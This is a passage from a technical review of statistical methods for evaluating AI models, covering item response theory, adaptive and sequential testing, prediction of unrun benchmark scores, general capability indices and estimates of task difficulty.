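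The study also counts a wrong answer on WMDP as "safe", so a high θ means little hazardous knowledge. A model that guesses will sometimes choose the right answer, which keeps its chance of a "safe" response well below 1. The 2PL cannot represent this upper limit.

Asking fewer multiple-choice questions saves little money. Running both WMDP and SafetyBench in full on all 29 models cost about $100 and took a day. If all the questions cost about the same, the full WMDP test cost less than a dollar per model.

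Calibration requires many models to answer all the items first. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its adaptive method saves enough testing to make up for this after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset. A test of hazardous capabilities that only a few laboratories run might take years to reach 70 evaluations.

### Why random items catch up

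One reason is that an adaptive test runs out of good items. AIR-Bench has few items with very high discrimination, and the adaptive test uses them first. It then has to move on to ordinary items, while a larger random sample includes some of the high-discrimination ones by chance.

A full benchmark score also averages over every item, including those that fit the IRT model badly. The average of a random sample gets closer to that score as the sample grows. An adaptive test concentrates on items near one ability level and uses the fitted curves to predict the rest, so errors in those curves still affect its estimate however many items it uses.

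Errors in the estimated item properties also affect which items look informative. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compares Fisher information calculated from a single best estimate of each item's properties with an average over all plausible values. Single estimates made many items look almost uninformative, especially for the weakest and strongest models. Averaging largely avoids this error, which matters for frontier models because they are usually at the top of the ability range. For models at the 75th percentile of ability, the two methods tended to rank items in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.40.

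Adaptive tests can also take longer even when they use fewer items. Each choice depends on the previous answer, so the items can't all run at once. For example, RE-Bench's seven problems could take 56 hours in sequence, compared with eight in parallel. Ling and colleagues add that models follow different paths through an adaptive test, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce. Evaluators can reduce the delay by choosing items in small batches.

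### Related items and error bars

Adding up information in this way requires local independence, which related items can violate. A model that happens to know about a particular virus will answer two questions about it correctly, so the second correct answer adds little evidence of general ability in biology.

A simple correction shows how much this can matter. Suppose n items each have information I, and the average correlation between their results is r after accounting for ability. The effective information is then about

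nI ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten items that each have information 1 and r = 0.1, the effective information is 5.3 instead of 10, and the standard error is 0.44 instead of 0.32. With 100 such items, the standard error is 0.33, although the usual formula would give 0.10. Adding more items could never bring it below 0.32. A stopping rule based on the usual formula would therefore end the test too early, and the reported error bar would be too narrow.

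The average correlations in the ATLAS data are much smaller, at 0.004 on HellaSwag and 0.011 on TruthfulQA. A correlation of 0.004 would increase the standard error for 41 items by only about 8%. But the items an adaptive test chooses may not be typical. When models tend to pass or fail related items together, the fitting procedure can overestimate those items' discrimination, and the test then chooses them more often.

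ATLAS's error bars appear too narrow. If the standard error on HellaSwag were 0.1, the average error would be about 0.08, roughly half the 0.157 that the researchers found. Related items are one possible cause. Others are errors in the item properties and the researchers' use of different estimation methods for the short and full tests.

The problem is probably worse when many scores come from one output. *CalibratedRubric* warns that rubric items applied to the same output may remain dependent. Limiting the number of items from any one topic, template or transcript reduces the problem.

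### Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold

A safety decision usually depends on whether one model has crossed a threshold, and a test can rank models well overall but still be seriously wrong about that one. If a test of ten models ranked the most capable one fourth and kept the others in order, its rank correlation would still be 0.93.

Ranking models and testing one against a threshold also call for different items. Balkır and colleagues designed their method for ranking. It keeps testing until it can order each pair of neighbouring models with 95% confidence or the budget runs out, and it used 2% of the items in their experiments. For a threshold decision, this would waste effort on separating two nearly equal models that were both far above the threshold. An evaluator would do better to choose items near the threshold and stop once the model is clearly on one side.

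The statistician Abraham Wald developed a suitable method, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses it to work out how much text it takes to tell which of two language models predicts better. The same method can test whether a model's ability is above or below a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is a 50% chance of success on a task with difficulty 1, which corresponds to an ability of θ = 1. The evaluator chooses one ability clearly below the threshold, 0.5, and one clearly above it, 1.5. Every test item has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1. A model with ability 1.5 passes each item 73% of the time, compared with 27% for a model with ability 0.5.

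After each answer, the evaluator divides the answer's probability at the higher ability by its probability at the lower ability, and adds the natural logarithm of the result to a running total. A pass adds ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and a failure adds about −1, so the total is roughly the number of passes minus the number of failures.

The boundaries depend on the error rates the evaluator will accept. If these are a 1% chance of clearing a model at 1.5 and a 5% chance of flagging a model at 0.5, the upper boundary is ln(0.99/0.05), or about 3.0, and the lower one is ln(0.01/0.95), or about −4.6. The evaluator then flags the model when passes exceed failures by three and clears it when failures exceed passes by five.

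On average, this takes about six items for a model with an ability of 1.5 and ten for a model with an ability of 0.5. A model exactly at the threshold takes 15 on average, and the evaluator would flag it 62.5% of the time. Setting the reference abilities at 0.75 and 1.25 would give greater precision but raise the average at the threshold to 60 items. Ling and colleagues similarly find that close cases may require almost the full benchmark.

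Items far from the threshold are much less useful than items at the threshold. If the items had a difficulty of −1, each pass would add only 0.04 to the total, and the model would need 72 passes in a row to reach the upper boundary instead of three.

The example assumes that the evaluator knows the item properties and that the answers are independent, so real error rates would be higher. A more basic problem is that few or no calibration models may have passed the items near a danger threshold, which leaves the difficulty of those items very uncertain.

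### Stopping without a calibrated item bank

Many tests of hazardous capabilities have no calibrated item bank. Evaluators can still give the items in random order and stop early, but they need a stopping rule that accounts for repeated checking. Applying an ordinary 5% significance test at each of five evenly spaced checks raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction from clinical trials that sets a stricter standard at every check so that the overall error rate stays at 5%. With five checks, a difference must reach about 2.41 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The method doesn't need earlier results from other models.

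They tried it on 206 models that process both images and text. One rule stopped testing a model once its score was either clearly below 60 points or known to within two points. This used 30% of the items on average, compared with 50% without the 60-point threshold. The reduction came from dropping 86 weak models early.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combines this kind of protection with choosing questions adaptively. Its method constructs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it. The method chooses questions partly using predictions based on earlier models. The intervals shrink more slowly when those predictions are wrong or when the method concentrates too heavily on a few questions.

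Evaluators also have to decide how many times to repeat each item, since a model's answers can vary. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) considers 100 prompts, each with its own success rate, where the evaluator wants to know how many exceed 95%. One of its simulations includes five prompts with a true rate of 93%. Telling 93% from 95% takes roughly 600 attempts per prompt, while a few attempts are enough for a prompt that always fails. Repeating every prompt equally would therefore waste most of the attempts on prompts that are easy to classify.

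*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI tool that decides when to stop repeating an item and when to stop a whole task. It stops when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. This interval contains the true score with 97% probability under the statistical model. In nine trials with about 2,000 planned responses each, stopping at a width of five percentage points removed 57–97% of the responses. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full-run scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 at most.

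In one set of simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The tool also assumes that items come in random order, so evaluators can't simply add it to an adaptive test that picks items by difficulty.

A narrow interval doesn't necessarily show which side of a threshold the true value is on either. If the threshold is 50%, the tool would stop testing at an interval of 48% to 52%, even though the true value could be on either side. It would keep testing at an interval of 70% to 90%, even though that whole interval is above the threshold.

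Early stopping is hardest when successes are rare. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, which delays stopping. The lowest success rate in the nine trials was about 5%, so they didn't test this safeguard, but Pilditch tested it separately.

The caution is necessary because a model with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row. An evaluator would need about 300 straight failures to rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence. At AISI's average of about $10 per cyber run, 300 attempts at a single task would cost about $3,000.

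## Predicting benchmarks that were not run and models stronger than any seen before

To predict a new model's score on a benchmark it hasn't attempted, forecasters need results from earlier models that took both that benchmark and some of those the new model has taken. They usually work with overall benchmark scores, because developers publish these far more often than answers to individual items.

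### Filling the gaps in a table of scores

Benchmark results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most cells are empty, because no developer runs every benchmark. Low-rank prediction assumes that a small number of traits (the rank) explains nearly all the differences between models. Each model gets a number for how much of each trait it has, and each benchmark gets a number for how much each trait matters for it. A program finds the numbers that best reproduce the known scores and uses them to calculate the missing ones.

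Here is a small invented table of percentage scores with one gap:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 27 |
| 2 | 73 | 73 | 50 |
| 3 | 88 | 88 | 73 |
| 4 | 50 | 88 | 62 |
| New | 88 | 50 | ? |

The pattern is easier to see in logits, where 27% is −1, 50% is 0, 62% is 0.5, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. From Model 1 to Model 3, every score rises by one logit at each step, so these models differ only in general strength. Model 4 has the same average as Model 2 on coding and mathematics, but it leans towards mathematics and does half a logit better on web search. Two numbers per model, general strength g and lean towards coding l, reproduce every known score:

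- coding = g + l
- mathematics = g − l
- web search = g − 0.5l − 1

The new model scores 2 on coding and 0 on mathematics, so g = 1 and l = 1. Its predicted score on web search is −0.5 logits, or 38%. A prediction from only one trait would have been 50%, the same as Model 2's score.

This is the multidimensional version of IRT applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Two known scores are just enough to find two numbers, but real scores are noisy, so forecasters need more than two. They also can't detect a trait that none of the known benchmarks measures. If web search also depended on a skill that the new model lacked, forecasters couldn't tell from its coding and mathematics scores.

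### BenchPress

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) applied this idea to public scores. The two Microsoft researchers collected results from developers' release documents and public leaderboards. They kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least eight models. That left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores for 2,604 of the 11,172 possible model-benchmark pairs.

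Their method, BenchPress, has four steps:

1. Convert each percentage score s to logits, log(s/(100 − s)). This spreads out scores near 0 and 100. Ratings that aren't percentages stay as they are.
2. Standardise each benchmark by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Fit the formula below to the known cells.
4. Reverse the first two steps to turn the predictions back into ordinary scores.

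The formula in step 3 is

predicted value = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where u₁ and u₂ describe the model and v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark. The program fixes the benchmark numbers and solves for the model numbers, then does the reverse, and keeps alternating. A penalty on large values stops it from fitting noise. Each model really gets three numbers, an average and two corrections, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the table as having two factors.

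The researchers chose this method from 84 combinations of score conversions and prediction methods. To test each combination, they hid some of every model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the table. BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points. Some regression methods were about as accurate but left many cells blank, because too few models had taken both benchmarks.

Part of the prediction error comes from variation in the scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a different test set-up can move a model's score on the same benchmark by more than five points. The researchers could check their predictions only against published scores, some of which they hid for the test. If developers tend to leave out disappointing results, unpublished scores may be harder to predict than the hidden ones.

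They also asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to predict the hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points when the names of models and benchmarks were removed. The error fell to 3.5 points when the names were included, possibly because GPT-5.5 remembered some published results.

### How many factors there are

Two factors gave the lowest error on hidden scores, and adding more made the predictions worse. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also examined blocks of the table with no missing scores, where the first factor explained 78–90% of the variance and the first two together explained 91–98%. However, these blocks were small. The widest covered 13 benchmarks but only six models. Five factors can always explain all the differences between six models, so a high figure for two is weaker evidence than it would be with more models.

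The first factor looks like general capability. All 133 benchmarks count towards it in the same direction, and it ranks models in nearly the same order as their average standardised scores do. The second factor separates coding and long-document benchmarks from web search, competition mathematics and CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors rather than two, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. They used different tasks and asked how many factors were needed to account for the correlations between scores, whereas Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked how many gave the best predictions from a mostly empty table. Adding a factor for a real but minor ability can make such predictions worse if there are too few scores to measure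 it. That two factors predicted best is therefore weak evidence that models have only two abilities.

### Five benchmarks in place of 133

BenchPress can also suggest which benchmarks to run. The program starts with none, adds whichever one reduces the error most, and repeats. The first five were:

- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions
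- Codeforces, a rating from programming contests
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU
- ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles

With these five, the median error across the table was 3.93 points. A cheaper set, made up of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the coding test Aider Polyglot and the mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME 2026, had a median error of 4.55 points. Both sets had clearly lower errors than randomly chosen sets of the same size.

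These figures overstate the method's accuracy because the program chose the five benchmarks using the same scores it was then judged on, and because the researchers counted the scores it was given as predictions with zero error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say the benchmarks should be chosen again for any new table of scores, so these five aren't a permanent short test.

The researchers also ran a stricter test on 27 models released between January 2025, when the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came out, and November 2025, when GPT-5.1 did. For each model, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier. They then revealed one, five or ten of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and predicted the rest.

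| Scores revealed | Median error (points) | Median percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 15.6% |
| 5 | 4.83 | 8.4% |
| 10 | 2.57 | 5.0% |

This is much closer to real use, and an error of about five points when five scores are revealed is a good result. But the revealed scores were again counted as having zero error, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. Suppose a model has 30 published scores. If ten are revealed, a third of its errors are zero by definition, and only about a quarter of the forecasts for the other 20 have errors below the reported median. If five are revealed, about 40% of the forecasts for the other 25 do. The median for one revealed score is hardly affected.

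### What makes a score hard to predict

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested several possible reasons for large errors. Three properties of a benchmark clearly mattered:

- Models' scores on it vary widely.
- Few models have taken it.
- No other benchmark in the table correlates strongly with it. The researchers removed every benchmark with a correlation of at least 0.85 and found that the errors grew.

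Removing the other benchmarks on the same subject had no detectable effect. A benchmark helps if its scores rise and fall with the target's, whatever its subject. A biology benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to a hazardous biology task, and a forecaster has to check the correlation instead of relying on the subject. New tests of hazardous capabilities are likely to have results for only a few models, which makes their scores difficult for BenchPress to predict.

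Prediction errors also varied about fortyfold between models. They were larger for weaker models, for models without step-by-step reasoning, and for models with few known scores or no close match in the table. They were also larger when all the other models in the table were old.

BenchPress can use some of these signs to estimate how reliable each forecast is. It also checks whether other prediction methods give similar answers. Among the 20% of forecasts it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points. An evaluator could skip the benchmarks with reliable forecasts and run the ones with unreliable forecasts. But the reliability estimate comes from the same kind of past data as the forecasts, so it may miss a change that affects only new models.

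### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A general capability index goes further and describes each model with a single number. The best-known public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The underlying statistical method gives each model a capability, and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Apart from any allowance for guessing, the expected score is

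score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

This is the 2PL with benchmarks in place of items, and the slope corresponds to discrimination. A program estimates all the numbers together from the known scores. It can compare two models that share no benchmarks if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Epoch AI's original analysis covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to get a value. Values can shift slightly when new results arrive, even for models whose own scores haven't changed.

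An evaluator can use the index to forecast a model's score by reading the expected score off a benchmark's curve. If a benchmark had a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2 per index point, the expected score would be 50% for a model at 145, 73% for a model at 150, and 88% for a model at 155.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value even if it is very capable in its field. It therefore publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, and one for cyber tasks that uses additional benchmarks. A model can have a general value of 155 but mathematics scores typical of a model at 160. Problems with the benchmarks also affect the index. For example, if a developer trains a model specifically for those benchmarks, its value will be too high.

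### One underlying ability or many that improve together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the index leaves out. It used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores from similar cases. The first factor explained about half of the variance. The second was only slightly larger than random data of the same shape would produce, and the rest looked like noise.

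Models high on the second factor did well on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, so Epoch AI called the factor "Claudiness". The second factor in BenchPress looks related, since four of its top five models are Claude models and competition mathematics is at the opposite end. The two analyses disagree about other benchmarks, so they may not have found exactly the same factor.

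Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay for all that work at once.

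Both explanations predict similar patterns on popular benchmarks but different forecasts for an unusual task. Suppose a new model scores 155 on the index, up from 145 for the previous model, and the task follows the curve in the example above. In the deep world, the expected score on the task rises from 50% to 88%, even if the developer has never considered the task. In the contingent world, the score may barely change unless the developer has trained the new model on something similar.

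This matters for dangerous capabilities because developers have reasons to avoid training models on weapons work. If the contingent explanation is right, a general index could overestimate how well models do such work. It could also badly underestimate a model trained specifically for it, because that training might hardly affect the general score.

The evidence so far doesn't settle the question. Epoch AI treats the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though such training could also improve other skills. BenchPress's accuracy doesn't help settle the question, because developers choose to report most of its benchmarks and probably try to improve their scores on them.

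A better test would use a new benchmark that measures something unusual and check whether scores on it follow the index. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. New benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which could make abilities look more separate than they are.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the dominant factor seemed largely to reflect model size. Larger models do better on most tasks, so a factor can account for much of the variation in scores without measuring an ability. Kearns built a statistical model that separates size from capability, and it predicted unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method based on scaling laws. The method would be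 hard to apply to frontier models because developers often keep their sizes secret. Only 25 of the 84 models in the BenchPress table have a disclosed size.

### Models stronger than the calibration set

Evaluators most need a forecast when a new model is better than its predecessors. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this case within single benchmarks. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each. Each method used a new model's answers to 50 items to predict the model's score on the whole benchmark.

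In the easier version of the test, the researchers randomly assigned three quarters of the models to the calibration set and predicted the scores of the rest. A model's score on 50 random items differed from its full score by 4.8 points on average. Using a regression to predict the full score from 50 random items reduced the error to 2.9 points. This was slightly better than doubling the sample to 100 items without a regression, which gave an error of 3.3. The regression also beat most of the methods that choose items carefully.

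In the harder version, the researchers calibrated on the weakest half of the models and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. The error of the random average hardly changed, at 4.6 points, because it doesn't use other models. The regression's error rose to 13.6 points. More items barely helped the regression, which was still off by 11.1 points with 200 items, while the random average was off by 2.0.

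A simplified example shows how a regression can underestimate a model much stronger than those used to calibrate it. Suppose the calibration models average 40% on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a score on 50 random items has a sampling error of about 7 points. The best straight-line forecast then moves each short-test score about a third of the way back towards 40%, which reduces errors on average. The forecast is 47% for a model that scores 50% on the short test, but only 74% for a much stronger model that scores 90%. Priors shrink ability estimates in the same way.

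Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, repeated the comparison on seven benchmarks with newer methods. They used 30 calibration models and 10% of the items, and again tested on the strongest 30% of models. Their best method, mRMR++, chooses items that predict the full score without duplicating one another. Its regression also accounts for pairs of items.

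The table shows the average error in points. "Similar" means the calibration models covered the same range of ability as the test models, and "stronger" means the calibration models came from the weakest half.

| Method | Zhang: similar | Zhang: stronger | Bowyer: similar | Bowyer: stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random item sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
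| mRMR++ | – | – | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Low-rank completion of item answers | 3.7 | 14.9 | – | – |
| IRT combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The methods that were most accurate for similar models were among the worst for stronger ones. mRMR++ also ranked the stronger models less accurately, with its rank correlation falling from 0.95 to 0.65. Calibrating on the weakest 70% of models, which left no gap below the test models, reduced its error only to 7.6 points.

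The IRT method did much better, though it never beat the random average on stronger models. It probably did better partly because it gives some weight to the model's actual score on the chosen items. Its S-shaped curves also allow ability to rise above the calibration range, while the regressions' weights are fitted only to the scores in the calibration data.

The second study isn't fully independent of the first, because Bowyer and colleagues used leaderboard results that Zhang and colleagues had already processed. The agreement between the studies is therefore better evidence about the methods than about new kinds of models.

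### Correcting the average

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) was the best method for predicting the scores of stronger models in both studies. It starts with the model's average score on a random sample of items and uses other models' results only to correct for a sample that is unusually easy or hard.

For each new model, a regression learns to predict whether that model will pass an item from how the calibration models did on it. The researchers fit the regression to the items they have tested and then apply it to every item in the benchmark. If n is the number of tested items and N is the total, the estimate is

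average on tested items + ((N − n)/N) × (average prediction for untested items − average prediction for tested items)

Suppose a model passes 60% of 50 random items from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts an average of 60% on those items and 55% on the other 950, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than the rest. The estimated pass rate on the full benchmark is 60 + 0.95 × (55 − 60), or about 55%.

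If the calibration models are a poor guide to the new model, the regression's predictions are poor too. But the predictions affect both averages in the correction, so if they are all 20 points too low, the error cancels out. The new model's real answers still set the overall level, and the estimate approaches the true score as more items are tested. An ordinary regression has no such guarantee because it learns the level from the calibration models.

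This protection makes AIPW less accurate when the new model resembles earlier ones, because AIPW doesn't assume that the new model's score will follow the old pattern. In the tests on similar models, AIPW's error was 3.3 points compared with 2.9 for the simple regression in the first study, and 2.4 compared with 1.5 for mRMR++ in the second.

AIPW's advantage on stronger models is also small. Zhang and colleagues found that with 50 items, its error was 12.6% lower than the random average's, about the same improvement as testing 65 random items instead. With 200 items, its error was only 2.3% lower. In the study by Bowyer and colleagues, the uncertainty ranges for AIPW and the random average overlapped. When extra items are easy to run, an evaluator can test a few more instead of using AIPW.

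### Why BenchPress did better on new models

BenchPress predicted new models' scores to within about five points, while most methods in the other two studies failed on stronger models. The low-rank method that Zhang and colleagues tried on item answers was among the worst, so low-rank prediction itself doesn't explain the difference. The studies left out different models and measured different things.

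Zeng and Papailiopoulos held out models by release date. When they predicted a model's scores, the table could include every model released up to the day before, and those were often almost as capable. They also chose the 27 models by release date and number of scores, and a newer model isn't always stronger. Zhang and colleagues held out models by strength and removed the fifth of models that ranked between the calibration and test groups, so a forecaster had to predict the scores of excellent models after seeing only mediocre ones.

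BenchPress was also less accurate when its table contained no recent models. In one experiment, the researchers predicted scores for the newest third of the models, using three known scores for each. The errors were larger when the table contained the oldest third of the models than when it contained the middle third.

The main danger in these studies was a gap in ability between the new model and those already tested, and an unfamiliar developer seemed to matter much less. The error of mRMR++ stayed at about 1.5 points when Bowyer and colleagues left out whole model families, such as Qwen or Llama, but kept calibration models with a wide range of scores. BenchPress likewise showed no clear loss when the researchers removed all other models from the developer of the model being predicted.

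BenchPress also started with better information, because five benchmark scores summarise hundreds or thousands of answers and so contain much less sampling noise than 50 individual answers. It reported median errors, counting each known score as an error of zero, while Zhang and colleagues reported the average error of their predictions. A few very bad forecasts would raise that average but might not change BenchPress's median.

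The results therefore support using BenchPress for a model that is slightly better than recent ones, on a benchmark that many of those models have been tested on. They offer much less support for using it on a model that is much better than recent ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't report separate errors for models stronger than everything in the table, which is the result a safety evaluator would most want to see.

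AIPW can't predict the score on a benchmark that was not run, because it needs the new model's answers to some random items from that benchmark. If evaluators can safely run even 50 such items, the plain average of the model's scores on them will stay accurate however strong the model is. If they can't run any, the forecast depends entirely on the new model following the pattern of earlier ones.

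## Estimating the difficulty of a task no model has attempted

Evaluators can estimate a model's ability, θ, from a short test, but to predict its performance on a new task they also need the task's difficulty, b. They normally estimate b from earlier models' answers, which don't exist for a task no model has attempted.

Researchers have also tried to estimate a task's difficulty from ratings of what it demands, from its wording, and from the time a person needs to complete it.

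### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which rates each item on 18 fixed scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive skills such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The other two are atypicality (how unusual the item is) and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would take. ADeLe also records each item's unguessability, the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

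The levels run from 0 to "5 or above". On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten can solve a level 2 item, and one in 10,000 can solve a level 5 item.

The language model GPT-4o assigned the levels using written rubrics with examples. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 items, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Because the rater judges a task without having to solve it, this approach can cover tasks that no model has attempted.

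The researchers rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and tested 15 models on them. They used each model's answers to build an ability profile with one score per scale. The score is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time, based on items where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 in natural science.

Unlike θ, these abilities don't depend on which other models the researchers tested. But ADeLe is a long test, with 6,179 items even in its reduced version.

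### Forecasts on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees. It uses an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to estimate the probability that the model will succeed. They compared it with two predictors that work from the item's text, a small Llama model fine-tuned for the purpose and a predictor based on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words).

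The table shows the AUROC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Items predicted | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The last row is the closest to a forecast for an unfamiliar hazardous task, because a "new task" could still come from a benchmark whose other tasks were in the training data, such as one subject in a test that covers many. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings kept much of their predictive value, while word embeddings did no better than guessing. The probabilities based on the ratings were also realistic. On average, predicted success rates differed from actual ones by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

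Accuracy fell most for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks for OpenAI's o1, and from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the strongest models. Current frontier models are much stronger than o1, so the problem is probably worse for them.

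Some of the accuracy comes from features that have little to do with ability. A predictor using only atypicality, volume and unguessability reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. The other 16 ratings did nearly as well alone as with those three, so the two sets contain much of the same information.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the research for a wider audience, gives the more impressive figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. In the 2025 study, the forecasts for these two models had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, but 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks. AUROC measures only how well the forecasts rank the items, so a score of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of forecasts are right.

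Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that needs no training. It subtracts each demand from the matching ability, converts each difference to a probability with the logistic function, and averages the probabilities, giving extra weight to low values. The best version had an AUROC of 0.76 on the same items used to build the ability profiles.

This formula can miss a single weakness that would make the model fail. Suppose a model's ability is four levels above the demand on 17 scales and three levels below it on the 18th, and the question is multiple choice with four options. The best version of the formula still gives an 82% chance of success. A task that is easy except for one piece of rare expertise would fit this description, and some weapons work might too.

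### Predicting difficulty from the wording

A program can also learn to predict difficulty directly from text. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to convert each question and a short description of its dataset into 4,096 numbers. They then fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to predict the question's difficulty. The data covered 172 models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets.

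They tested the formula on questions left out of the fit. Rasch forecasts based on the predicted difficulties were about as accurate as forecasts based on difficulties estimated from models' answers. This could save a lot of work when evaluators add questions to an existing benchmark. But the left-out questions came from the same 22 datasets, so the formula had been fitted to many similar questions and could capture how hard each dataset was overall.

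Results on agent tasks suggest that a task's text only weakly predicts its difficulty. *Messier* (2026) tests text-based predictions on 9,299 tasks from many agent benchmarks. Its best predictor used the instructions, a description of the environment and even the reference answer. It scored 0.51 on the study's measure of fit, compared with 0.47 for predicting the average difficulty of the task's benchmark, which isn't available for a new kind of task. The text was more useful for telling harder tasks from easier ones within a benchmark, with a score of 0.30 against −0.08, but that is still a weak prediction.

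Data on agent tasks is also scarce. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which adapts the method of Truong and colleagues to coding agents, notes that results for individual tasks aren't public for many major agent benchmarks.

A high accuracy figure in this area may not measure how well a method predicts difficulty in advance. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a Rasch model reaches an AUROC of 0.94 on agents' results, but the researchers had fitted its difficulties to those same results. The figure shows that a single difficulty per task describes past runs well, which makes that difficulty a sensible target for prediction.

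A simpler approach is to ask a language model how hard a question is. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) tested this with ten models and 1,031 questions from Brazil's national school exam. The official difficulty of each question comes from real students' results. The best models' estimates had a moderate rank correlation with the official difficulties but were consistently too low.

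If every difficulty estimate is one logit too low, a task with a true success rate of 27% gets a forecast of 50%. Evaluators can correct this error if they know the real difficulty of some similar tasks, but they can't measure the error on hazardous tasks that nobody has run. A task's difficulty may also differ between students and AI models.

### Using the time a person needs

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, link difficulty to human working time. They fitted the 2PL to models' results on several agent benchmarks, including 170 software and research tasks from METR. METR had recorded how long each of these took a person who knew the field but was new to the task. The researchers then fitted a straight line between the tasks' difficulties and the logarithm of those times:

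log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line explained 81% of the variation in log time. Tasks took people about 2.26 times as long for each extra unit of difficulty.

The same line can be used to measure a model's ability by how long a human takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For the best models released in 2025, this was between 1 and 2.5 hours. For an 80% chance, it was less than an hour.

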